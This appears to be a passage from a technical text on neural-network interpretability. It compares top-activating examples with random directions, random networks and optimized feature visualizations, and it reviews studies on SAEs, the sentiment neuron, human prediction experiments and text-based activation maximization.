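Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested random directions long before the BERT study. They compared the top images for single units with the top images for random directions in the same layer, using networks trained on handwritten digits and on ImageNet. They drew the images from data the networks hadn't been trained on.

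The two kinds of search gave equally tidy results. The top digits for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction were all 2s with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there is "no distinction" between single units and random combinations of them, and that the meaning is in the layer as a whole. But their evidence is a few rows of pictures, with no scores or blind raters, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

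*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports such a difference after comparing the units of AlexNet with random rotations of the same layer. A rotation replaces every unit with a combination of units but keeps all the information in the layer. The paper scores units and combinations by their overlap with outlined concepts, as for the airplane unit. Rotation significantly reduced interpretability, and for most concepts the best single unit matched better than the best combination.

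Both results can be right. If the layer groups similar images as BERT groups similar sentences, almost any direction will have top images that resemble each other. The overlap score is stricter because it also falls when the concept appears where the unit is inactive. Szegedy's result therefore shows only that top images are a poor way to find out whether single units are special, not that the units are meaningless.

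### Networks that have learned nothing

A random direction in a trained network can still benefit from the training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, removed the training as well. They worked with Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

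- the ordinary trained model
- the model at initialization, before any training
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters labeled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, using each feature's top examples. The model then received the label and some snippets with highlighted tokens, and judged whether the highlights marked the tokens that activate the feature. The score is the probability that a correctly highlighted snippet ranks above an incorrectly highlighted one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

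In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlap, while the control stays near 0.5. Heap and colleagues also print some randomly chosen features in full. The 16 from the trained model average 0.85, and the 16 from the model with random weights and trained embeddings average 0.87. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell which model had learned anything.

This happens because a random network passes on structure already in its input. Suppose three tokens have the two-number input vectors below, and the network multiplies each vector by the random matrix $W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$.

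| Token | Input vector | After the random weights | Activation along (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tasks | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 5 |
| small | (0, 1) | (−1, 3) | 1 |
| Stark | (−1, −1) | (−1, −4) | −6 |

A feature that responds to the direction (2, 1) with a threshold of 2 fires only on "tasks", so its top examples will all contain "tasks" and the label "tasks" will be correct. A different random matrix would only change which direction the SAE has to learn. In the control, "tasks" has a new vector each time it occurs, so no direction can pick it out.

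More generally, if the input is a sparse mixture of patterns, $x = Dz$ with most entries of $z$ equal to zero, then $Wx = (WD)z$ is a mixture with the same sparse $z$. Real transformers also mix in information from earlier tokens and apply nonlinear functions, so the argument is only approximate. Heap and colleagues found signs in toy models that random layers can also make their inputs sparser, but they did not settle which effect matters more.

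The trained and random models' features did differ in complexity. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens in its top examples, on a scale where 0 means a single token accounts for all of it. Among the printed features from layer 12 onwards, the ten from the trained model average 0.47 and the ten from the random model average 0.06. The random model's features have higher label scores in these layers, 0.90 against 0.81. The sample is small, but the result makes sense, because a feature that fires only on "record" is easier to describe than one that fires on many different words. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still got high scores.

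So a high label score shows that a feature is easy to describe, but not that the network learned it. The labels of the random network's features may still be true, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. Their study covers one family of models, one corpus and one labelling model. In the smaller Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. The result may also be specific to language, where single tokens carry so much meaning. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier chess study in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

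In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and picked 200 features at random from each. GPT-4o-mini labelled each feature from up to 15 top examples, then used the label to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature (half did). Its accuracy averaged 90% for fully trained SAEs and 87% for a partly random version.

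That version is less random than it sounds. Each feature adds a pattern $d_j$ to the reconstruction, and this pattern must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value, which leaves up to 36% of its squared length free to learn. The weights $w_j$ are unrestricted. They determine when a feature fires, which is all that its top examples depend on.

The version that fixes $w_j$ at random values is a better test of top examples, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 70%. Trained SAEs clearly beat randomness here. Even so, 30% of 200 features would be 60, which is plenty for someone who wants to show a few good ones. Labels from the partly random SAEs include "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

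### Stopping at the first label that fits

Some labels in the random networks also describe the examples but clearly miss what activates the unit. In one of Heap's networks with random weights and trained embeddings, a feature has the label "References to physical body parts or objects held in the hand". Three of its five printed examples contain the phrase "on the other hand", in passages about share prices, an electronic circuit and a motorcycle. The feature almost certainly responds to the token "hand", regardless of the word's meaning. The label still scored 0.92, presumably because a highlighted "hand" looks like a match for it.

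Another feature, also from a network with random embeddings, has a label about people or entities with authority over something. Its top three examples mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. "Contains the token *Stark*" fits better and is much more specific, though the original label isn't absurd, since a university orchestra, a lighting designer and a superhero might all have some authority.

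The examples in both cases have something in common, so comparing them with random draws wouldn't reveal the problem. The reader has to look for a second label that also fits, starting with the dullest ones, such as a shared token, a shared spelling, a similar length or the same position in the text. If a dull label covers all the examples, the more interesting one needs separate evidence. For "hand", that evidence could be the unit activating on sentences about gloves and fingers that never use the word.

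### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, and that researchers should test their claims against randomized networks.

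The paper demonstrates this with a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. It searches each layer for patterns of activation that correlate with whether the review is positive, and several pass the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$. With 768 neurons and no real effect, about 38 would be expected to pass. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each neuron would need $p < 0.000065$. Browsing top examples is also a series of tests, although nobody computes a $p$-value.

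That correction is enough for the salmon, but not for an effect that is far above chance yet no larger than in a random network. The paper trains probing classifiers to predict sentiment from each layer of the real BERT, and all of them easily beat guessing. It then repeats this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the real model is statistically distinguishable from the copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers are distinguishable from the copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the token embeddings and survives passing through even random layers.

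The proposed test computes some measure of success, $T$, on the real network and on $B$ randomized ones:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{real}}\}}{B + 1}$$

For top examples, $T$ could be the number of units out of 50 in which annotators find a pattern. If 20 random networks all have a lower $T$ than the real one, $\hat{p} = 1/21$, just under 0.05. Annotators would have to read 1,050 sets of examples, 50 for each of the 21 networks, so the full test is only practical with automatic scoring or a smaller sample. Even reading the sets for 50 units from one random network would be more than most papers do.

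The baseline has to match the claim. If a trained network and a random one both have a feature that fires on "tasks", this undermines the claim that training produced the feature, but it is still true that the feature fires on "tasks". As alternatives to random weights, the paper suggests partly trained networks, networks with one randomized block, and random rotations of a layer, which take almost no compute.

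The paper's broader criticism is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same observations equally well, as the labels for "hand" do. Comparison with a random network cannot show which one is right. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that remains, which for a unit would mean publishing two or three labels instead of one. Its experiments all concern probing classifiers, so the argument about top examples depends mainly on studies like Heap's.

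### The sentiment neuron

The sentiment neuron is the best-known single unit in a language network and a standard example of what single neurons can mean. Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on tens of millions of Amazon reviews, then trained a linear classifier to predict from the LSTM's final state whether a review was positive. One unit strongly predicted sentiment, and the classifier gave it an unusually large weight. The researchers hand-picked this unit from thousands because it stood out.

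A case like this makes it easy to make the three assumptions that Leavitt and Morcos warn about: that the unit's examples are representative, that the unit has a distinct function, and that it is typical. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest report results relevant to all three. They trained classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone.

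| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

The neuron does track sentiment, since a classifier using it alone comes within about three percentage points of the accuracy of one using all the units. But removing it never lowers accuracy by as much as one point, and slightly raises it on the first dataset. The other units together carry nearly all the same information, so sentiment isn't stored only in this neuron. The LSTM itself may still use the neuron, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's inputs.

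They also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most beat the sentiment neuron. They present this as evidence against relying on one understandable neuron, but it could just as well count in the neuron's favour, since it takes about a hundred ordinary units to match it. A few other units predict sentiment about as well on their own, but many hardly predict it at all.

Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every review in the test set to see what the final state responds to. Accuracy on the Stanford data fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. Adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.2%. One added word made little difference to the much longer IMDb reviews, but ten reduced accuracy to about 50%. When they used the LSTM's state averaged over the whole text instead of its final state, accuracy barely changed.

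So the final state seems to follow the most recent words more than the review as a whole. The test used all the units, so it doesn't show how much the sentiment neuron contributed to the errors. If the neuron behaves the same way, "sentiment of the latest words" would be a better label than "sentiment of the review". A list of strongly positive reviews would probably not reveal the difference, because most such reviews are positive throughout.

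### A procedure for reading examples

The blind annotation that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for BERT is a good method to follow, and with a few additions it can catch most of the errors above.

Researchers should draw units at random from all those that ever activate. If they have a reason to choose differently, the paper should state the selection rule and the number of candidates so that readers know what they are looking at. For example, it should say "the ten features with the largest effect, out of 2.1 million" rather than "some interesting features."

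For each unit, the researcher can collect the top 20 examples, give the annotator those with odd ranks and set aside those with even ranks, so that both halves activate the unit about equally strongly. The annotator should also read sets of randomly drawn examples and sets of top examples for random directions, in shuffled order. Sets from a randomized network are worth including if the researcher wants to claim that the pattern comes from training.

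The real and random sets have to look alike. If the viewer highlights the strongest token only in real sets, annotators will quickly learn to tell the two apart. Each text in a random set therefore needs a highlighted token too, and the viewer should hide the activation values. Annotators also need the option of answering "no pattern".

The label should not change once the annotator has written it. A second person receives the label and 20 new texts, ten of them the even-ranked examples and ten drawn at random from the same corpus, and picks the ten that best fit the label. Someone who guesses will get five right on average, eight or more right 1.2% of the time, and nine or more right about once in 1,800 attempts. Nine is therefore a reasonable pass mark even for a study of 50 units, because the chance of reaching it by guessing is below the Bonferroni threshold of 1 in 1,000.

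This test catches patterns that exist only in the first ten examples, but not a label like the one for "hand", because the held-out examples would also contain "hand". So the annotator should write down at least one rival label before seeing those examples, and then search the corpus for texts that fit one label but not the other.

The paper should report how many units the annotators read, how often they found no pattern or disagreed, and how often they found a pattern in each kind of random set. It should also describe what else the researcher tried, such as other corpora or longer lists of examples. Printing a few failed units next to the successful ones would give readers a better idea of the method than printing more successes.

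### When one hand-picked unit is enough

Researchers need all this to support claims about how many units are readable or what units are generally like, but they need less to show that at least one unit of some kind exists. One unit that reliably tracks sentiment refutes the claim that single units never do, however the researcher found it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar exception for exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

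The sentiment neuron is good evidence that a single unit can strongly predict sentiment. Nvidia reproduced the network and found one such unit, as did Donnelly and Roegiest later, although its sign was reversed in both reproductions. A coincidence in the original network would be unlikely to recur in both.

However, picking the best unit from many requires stronger evidence. A coincidence with odds of 1 in 1,000 will turn up about nine times among BERT's 9,216 neurons. A fair test compares the best real unit with the best one from a search of similar size where there is nothing to find. Le and colleagues made such comparisons for their face neuron.

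Leavitt and Morcos think that existence proofs are weak evidence even when they succeed. We should find selective neurons if they are important to a network, but we might also find them if they aren't. They would prefer a prediction that could fail in an informative way. For example, if a network relies on single neurons that respond to curves, disabling them should reduce its accuracy on round objects, and disabling the most selective ones should reduce it most. If disabling a combination of neurons that represents curves reduces accuracy more, the network relies more on the combination, however convincing the single neurons' top images look.

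## Comparing real examples with inputs built to excite the unit

If all the photographs that most strongly activate a unit show baseballs, the unit may respond to the whole ball or only to the lines of stitching across it, and more photographs of baseballs won't show which. Researchers can instead build an input from scratch that activates the unit as strongly as possible. Erhan and colleagues proposed this method, called activation maximization, as an alternative to searching real data. People who use it on image networks usually call the results feature visualizations.

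### Climbing the gradient

Training changes a network's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. Activation maximization uses the same calculus but leaves the weights alone and changes the input. It starts from an image of random noise, $x_0$, and computes the gradient $\nabla_x u(x_0)$, which tells us how much the unit's activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

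$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \eta \, \nabla_x u(x_n),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size.

A unit that responds to stripes in a row of four pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, might compute $u(x) = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4)$. The noise image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5) gives an activation of 0.2. The gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1), so a step of size 0.1 leads to (0.6, 0.3, 0.7, 0.4), with an activation of 0.6. After five steps, with values kept between 0 and 1, the noise has become the striped image (1, 0, 1, 0), with an activation of 2, even though no one supplied a picture of stripes.

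On a real network, this plain version works badly. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found that even with a carefully tuned step size, the image fills with noise and fine repetitive patterns that don't occur in photographs. Some of what the unit detects is usually still visible, but the patterns dominate. They suspect that layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones are part of the cause, because these layers leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

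Researchers therefore maximize something more complicated than the activation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \Big( \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[u(\tau(x))\big] - \lambda R(x) \Big)$$

Here $R(x)$ is a penalty for not looking like an image, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. $\tau$ is a small random change, such as shifting the image by a pixel, rotating it by five degrees or enlarging it by a tenth. Most of the noise stops activating the unit after a slight shift, so averaging over such changes favours patterns that still activate it.

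A common choice for $R$ is the total difference between neighbouring pixels. For the four-pixel unit, the penalty can change the answer:

| Image | Activation | Penalty $R$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| One edge (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Plain grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stripes score highest under the light penalty, but a single edge scores highest under the heavier one, and a reader would then label the unit an edge detector. If $\lambda$ were above 1, the best image would be plain grey. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that penalties on fine detail also discourage real edges.

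A second model trained on real images can provide a stronger penalty by restricting the search to images that are plausible under that model. This gives the most photorealistic results, but makes it unclear how much of the picture comes from the unit and how much from the second model. Researchers are still working on this trade-off. *VITAL* (2025), for example, tries to make the pictures easier to understand by aligning their statistics with those of real images.

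The number of steps matters too. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) write in *Don't trust your eyes* that there is no principled way to choose it, and that for one of their figures they used whatever number looked best. So feature visualization has researcher degrees of freedom, and a reader who sees only the final image can't tell how many settings the researchers tried.

### Baseballs or stripes

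In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues argue that optimization is worth the trouble because it separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies it. They compare photographs with optimized images for several channels of GoogLeNet (Inception-V1), an ImageNet network. The caption for unit 6 in a middle layer reads "Baseball—or stripes?" because the photographs that activate the unit suggest baseballs, but the optimized image suggests stripes. In similar captions, they ask whether one unit responds to animal faces or only snouts, and whether another responds to clouds or just fluffiness.

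In photographs, a baseball's stitching appears with the ball, and probably with a glove and some grass. The optimizer adds only what raises the activation, so if stripes alone activate the unit, it should not produce a whole baseball. Anything missing from its picture is probably unnecessary for activating the unit.

An optimized picture of stripes is a good reason to take "stripes" seriously as a rival label, which a reader of ten baseball photographs might never think of. But this assumes the optimizer found something that also activates the unit in photographs. The picture doesn't show that striped shirts activate the unit, so someone has to test the network on photographs of striped shirts.

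Olah and colleagues place real examples and optimized images on one scale, according to how tightly the method restricts the image. With no restriction, the optimizer produces noise. Searching a corpus is the tightest restriction, equivalent to an infinite penalty on every image outside the corpus. Loose restrictions avoid misleading correlations but produce images unlike any the network will receive in use. Tightening them makes the images realistic but brings the correlations back. On this view, a top example is a result of activation maximization, with the choice of corpus taking the place of $R$.

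Optimization is also more flexible than searching a corpus. Olah and colleagues can add two units together and optimize an image to excite both. Adding a unit for black and white to one for mosaics gives a black-and-white mosaic, which a corpus might not contain. But random directions are still a problem with optimized images, because Olah and colleagues find that they often look interpretable too, although less often than single units do.

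### Asking for several different images

An optimization usually returns one input, so if a unit responds to several kinds of input, the result may show only one of them. Searching a corpus has a clear advantage here, as Olah and colleagues say, because it can return many varied examples at every level of activation.

Their remedy is to optimize several images together and reward them for being different. For each image $a$, they compute a table $G^a$ that records how strongly each pair of channels in the layer is active at the same positions:

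$$G^a_{ij} = \sum_{p} h^a_i(p) \, h^a_j(p),$$

where $h^a_i(p)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$. This table describes the texture of an image and mostly ignores where things are. If $g_a$ is the table written out as one long vector, the diversity term is

$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\langle g_a, g_b \rangle}{\lVert g_a \rVert \, \lVert g_b \rVert}.$$

It is highest when the images have different textures, and the optimizer maximizes it together with the activation.

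For unit 143 in the same layer as the baseball unit, the ordinary optimized image shows two eyes with downward curves above them, so the unit appears to detect the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues generated several images, some had no eyes and one had curves that went upwards. The images all had a furry texture, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur. They checked this against photographs and found it broadly right. One photograph even showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat.

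In this case the hypothesis came from the optimized images and was then tested on real photographs. The spoon is the most useful example because it has the texture but no dog. Someone who started from the photographs could easily have dismissed it as an exception.

Building inputs that differ from one another can also reveal that a unit is polysemantic. For unit 55 in a later layer, the method produced cats, foxes and cars. But pushing the inputs to differ can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, and blend things that people would keep apart. For a unit that responds to balls, the method doesn't produce one clear football and one clear tennis ball. Grouping real examples separates the kinds of ball more naturally.

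### The grey square

A few days after *Feature Visualization* appeared, Ferenc Huszár objected in *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles* (2017) that the input that excites a unit most may look nothing like the inputs it normally responds to. Leavitt and Morcos later used his example to show how visualizations can mislead.

Suppose a unit detects Gaussian noise, the kind of random static in which each pixel varies independently around mid-grey. One way to detect it would be to measure how probable an image is under the noise distribution. Let each pixel be 0 at mid-grey, with a standard deviation of 1. Up to a constant, the log of the probability density is

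$$u(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2.$$

This is highest when every pixel is 0, so the best input for a static detector is a plain grey square with no static.

Samples of real noise are almost never close to the grey square, because that would require thousands of pixels to be near zero at once. With 10,000 pixels, the squared pixel values add up to about 10,000, so a typical sample is about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ from the centre, and its score is around −5,000. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at about that distance, which is why Huszár compares the distribution to a soap bubble.

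In this example, a search through photographs of static would give the right label, while the optimized image would be useless. The optimized image would also fail to distinguish this unit from others because, as Huszár points out, noise with correlations between pixels looks different but can have the same grey square as its most probable image. A corpus search can also mislead, since a single blank grey image would rank first, but a reader who saw nine examples of static below it would be suspicious.

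Huszár concludes that a unit may still detect baseballs even if its optimized image contains none. He thinks such images are beautiful but have limited diagnostic value. He adds that we have only ever seen typical images, so even the true optimum of a perfect image model might look strange to us.

The example shows that such a mismatch is possible, but not that it's common. A different unit might detect static by activating more as the contrast between neighbouring pixels grew. The image that excited it most would then be a harsh black-and-white pattern, which looks much more like static than a grey square does. We need experiments to find out whether real units behave like Huszár's.

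### Which pictures help people predict a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested both real and synthetic images on people. In their task, which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later adopted, participants study reference images for a channel and then choose which of two new photographs activates it more. The channels came from Inception-V1, and the two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. The reference images were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with Olah's method, and a control condition had no reference images.

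| | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten participants, full set of reference images | 82% ± 4 | 92% ± 2 |
| 23 participants, full set | 72% ± 4 | 91% ± 3 |
| 23 participants, a single strongly activating image | 64% ± 5 | 73% ± 4 |

The synthetic images clearly helped, since participants without reference images did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. But photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline, helped more. In the first experiment, participants answered wrongly 18% of the time with synthetic images and 8% with photographs. They were also less confident with synthetic images, and their correct answers took about 3.7 seconds longer.

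Experts did no better than lay participants, so familiarity with networks doesn't explain the gap between photographs and synthetic images. Participants still did better with photographs on channels picked for their especially clear synthetic images, and those channels were not significantly easier than random ones, so a bad choice of channels doesn't explain the gap either. The small number of participants is less of a concern because the second experiment repeated the main result with new people.

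The more serious objection is that the test favours photographs, because the new images and the natural reference images were both photographs with extreme activations. Someone who wrongly believes that unit 6 detects baseballs will still choose correctly whenever the strongly activating photograph shows a baseball. People can therefore do as well by knowing what usually accompanies the cause as by knowing the cause itself, and optimization is supposed to separate the two. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to understand how networks respond to natural inputs. That is reasonable for someone who will use the network on similar photographs, but it doesn't settle whether "baseball" or "stripes" is the better label.

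A later study by many of the same researchers, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested more directly whether people knew what causes a unit to activate. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square patch hidden in a different place, and guessed which copy activated the unit more. They were right 60% of the time without reference images, about 67% with synthetic ones, and 66% to 67% with photographs or other alternatives.

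This removes much of the advantage that photographs had, and the two kinds of picture perform about equally well. That is disappointing for optimization, because the main reason to use it was to isolate causes. Top examples didn't help much either, since nine photographs improved people's guesses about which part of an image matters by only six or seven percentage points. Someone who has seen a unit's top examples may know what kind of image activates it but still have little idea which part of the image is responsible.

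### Whether the network handles both kinds of image alike

A feature visualization is supposed to explain how a network responds to ordinary images. If it does, a synthetic image of a cat should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues checked this for output units of Inception-V1, whose meanings are known because each unit stands for one ImageNet class. They chose ten classes at random and generated ten synthetic images for each.

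For every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They then compared three averages: $r_{\text{same}}$ for two photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ for photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{syn}}$ for a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class. The normalized similarity is

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{syn}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

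As an invented example, suppose that in some layer two cat photographs correlate at 0.30, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.20, and a cat photograph and a synthetic cat at 0.21. Then $s$ is 0.1, and in that layer the synthetic cat is hardly more similar to a cat photograph than an aeroplane is.

The similarity was roughly zero throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthetic image may differ from a photograph in colours and simple textures, which the early layers respond to. But the gap extends into middle layers that Olah and colleagues describe as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

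If Olah is right, we should expect some gap. Two photographs of cats may resemble each other partly because both contain a sofa, and an image that isolates what excites the unit should leave the sofa out. This could lower the similarity below 1, but it's hard to see how it could lower it almost to zero in so many layers. A more important limit is that the check covers only output units, while most people use these pictures to label hidden ones. An optimizer has to work backwards through the whole network to excite an output unit, so images for units in early layers might do better.

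Real top examples pass this check trivially because they are photographs, and the network processes them as it processes other photographs. This advantage may explain why Borowski's participants found them more helpful. But passing doesn't make a label right, since the photographs of baseballs pass whether the unit responds to balls or to stripes.

### What no maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what someone could conclude from a perfect feature visualization, one that gives the inputs that activate a unit most and least, along with the two activation values. They treat the unit as a function $f$ from images to numbers and count the visualization as useful if it helps predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

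Guessing the midpoint between a unit's lowest and highest activation for every image is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no method of predicting activations from the visualization can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any method, there is another unit with exactly the same visualization for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

The proof is short enough to follow with an image that has a single pixel. Consider two units:

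$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\; 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - 2x)$$

| Pixel value | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units reach their minimum of 0 on a black pixel and their maximum of 1 on a white one, so both can have the same visualization. Yet on mid-grey, $f_1$ is at its minimum and $f_2$ at its maximum. Anyone who has only the visualization must make the same prediction for both units, and it will be off by at least 0.5 for one of them. They can't even say whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. (The second unit also reaches 1 on other greys, but the visualization reports only one maximum.)

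Both functions are made of straight pieces and never decrease, and a tiny neural network can compute either of them, so the guarantee fails for neural networks in general. It holds only under strong assumptions, for example that the activation is a straight-line function of a single input, or that it changes very slowly as the image changes.

The theorem also applies to real images when a researcher looks only at the top examples. Two units can have the same five or ten strongest images in a corpus and behave completely differently on the next image. But unlike a single optimized image, a corpus lets the researcher check how the unit behaves beyond the top examples, by looking at some of the other images whose activations have already been computed.

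The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it is compatible with Borowski's participants doing well. Geirhos and colleagues explain that for every unit a person reads correctly, there is another possible unit that the same person would misread. Training may rarely produce such misleading units, but nobody has proved that, and the person can't tell from the picture whether a unit is one of them. I would rely more on the human experiments to judge how often the pictures help, and more on the theorem to judge whether a picture proves what a unit means.

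The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Using human scores for 84 units, Geirhos and colleagues found that people did better when the first steps of the optimization followed a straighter line (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the size of the turns and the scores). A measure based on the whole path showed no relation to the scores, so they call the correlation preliminary.

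Someone who controls a network can also alter it so that either the real examples or the built inputs mislead, while its ordinary behaviour stays almost the same. Both are therefore weak evidence in an audit of a network whose owner has something to hide.

### Why text is harder

Gradient ascent changes an input in small steps, such as making a pixel 1% brighter. Text doesn't allow such steps, because no word lies 1% of the way from "dock" to "ship". The gradient can point towards a vector that would activate a unit more, but there may be no token near that vector. Trying every text is also infeasible, because BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows about $7 \times 10^{44}$ texts of ten tokens.

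One response is to let the optimizer use vectors that don't correspond to any token. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel and colleagues did this for 924 neurons, 77 in each of BERT's 12 layers. BERT normally receives a token as a list of 30,522 numbers, all zeros except for a single 1. They instead put a list of random numbers between the usual start and end markers and optimized it for 5,000 steps with no penalty. They then compared the result with every word in the vocabulary.

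| | Optimized vector | Best single word |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Average length of the vector | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Cosine similarity to the nearest word | 0.124 | 1 |

The optimized vectors activated the neurons about 33 times as strongly as the best word, and their slightly greater length can't explain the difference. They also didn't resemble words. Between real words, the similarity of "sofa" to "couch" is 0.67, and even "sofa" and "unit" have a similarity of 0.15. For one first-layer neuron, the three words nearest to the optimized vector were "swollen", "triassic" and "skate". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimized vector wasn't the word that activated the neuron most.

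Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't generally encode words. They also argue that explanations based on real words are unfaithful, since words produce only about 3% of a neuron's potential activation. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because BERT receives only tokens, so the other 97% plays no part in how it processes text. The optimized vectors are closer to the noisy images that Olah and colleagues got without penalties, or to Huszár's grey square. The comparison also includes only single words, and a neuron may respond much more strongly to a phrase.

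Optimizing for groups of neurons gave more encouraging results. When the researchers optimized one vector for 250 to 450 neurons that a particular word activates strongly, the vector came out close to words in meaning. Perhaps the many neurons constrain the vector as a penalty constrains an image.

The alternative is to force the optimizer back to real tokens. Poerner and colleagues (2018) did this for a small image and language model with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which lets the optimizer work with mixtures of tokens while pushing each mixture towards a single token. Bäuerle and Wexler applied a similar method to BERT in *What Does BERT Dream Of?* (2020). The results are words, but Baeumel and colleagues object that the restriction rules out any optimum that lies between words.

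More recent methods search among real tokens from the start. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (2024), Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar use the gradient only to pick candidate token replacements, then run the model to see which of them work. They search for prompts that activate a unit strongly and are fluent, meaning that the model assigns the text a high probability. The method returns a range of prompts, from readable ones with lower activations to garbled ones with higher activations. $\lambda$ controls the same trade-off for images, but here the reader can see several settings at once.

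### What to make of a disagreement

Real examples are the better starting point for learning what a unit does on data like the corpus. They are easier to read than optimized inputs, the network processes them normally, and people predict the unit's activations better from them. Optimized inputs are more useful when properties always occur together in the corpus, or when the corpus may lack something the unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues recommend optimized inputs for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis, and always alongside other evidence, including real examples.

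When the top-activating photographs show baseballs and the optimized image shows stripes, there are two main explanations. The unit may respond to stripes, and baseballs may be the most common striped objects in the corpus. Or the optimizer may have found a pattern that excites the unit but never occurs in photographs. A quick first check is to compare the activations. Optimized images usually produce much higher activations than any photograph, so a large gap is normal, but it means the image is outside the range in which the unit has been observed. A better test is to measure the unit's response to photographs of striped things that aren't baseballs and of baseballs with the stitching out of view, or to stripes drawn by hand.

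If the photographs contain a theme that the optimized image lacks, the optimizer may have reached a different local maximum of the unit's activation. Running it again with a diversity term, or starting from one of the unexplained photographs, may recover the theme. *Feature Accentuation* (Hamblin, Fel and colleagues, 2024) develops the second approach into a method that changes a real image to increase the unit's activation, showing what the unit responds to in that image. The original photograph stays recognizable, which makes the change easier to interpret than a picture built from noise. The method still needs restrictions, because the optimizer can raise the activation through changes too small for people to see.

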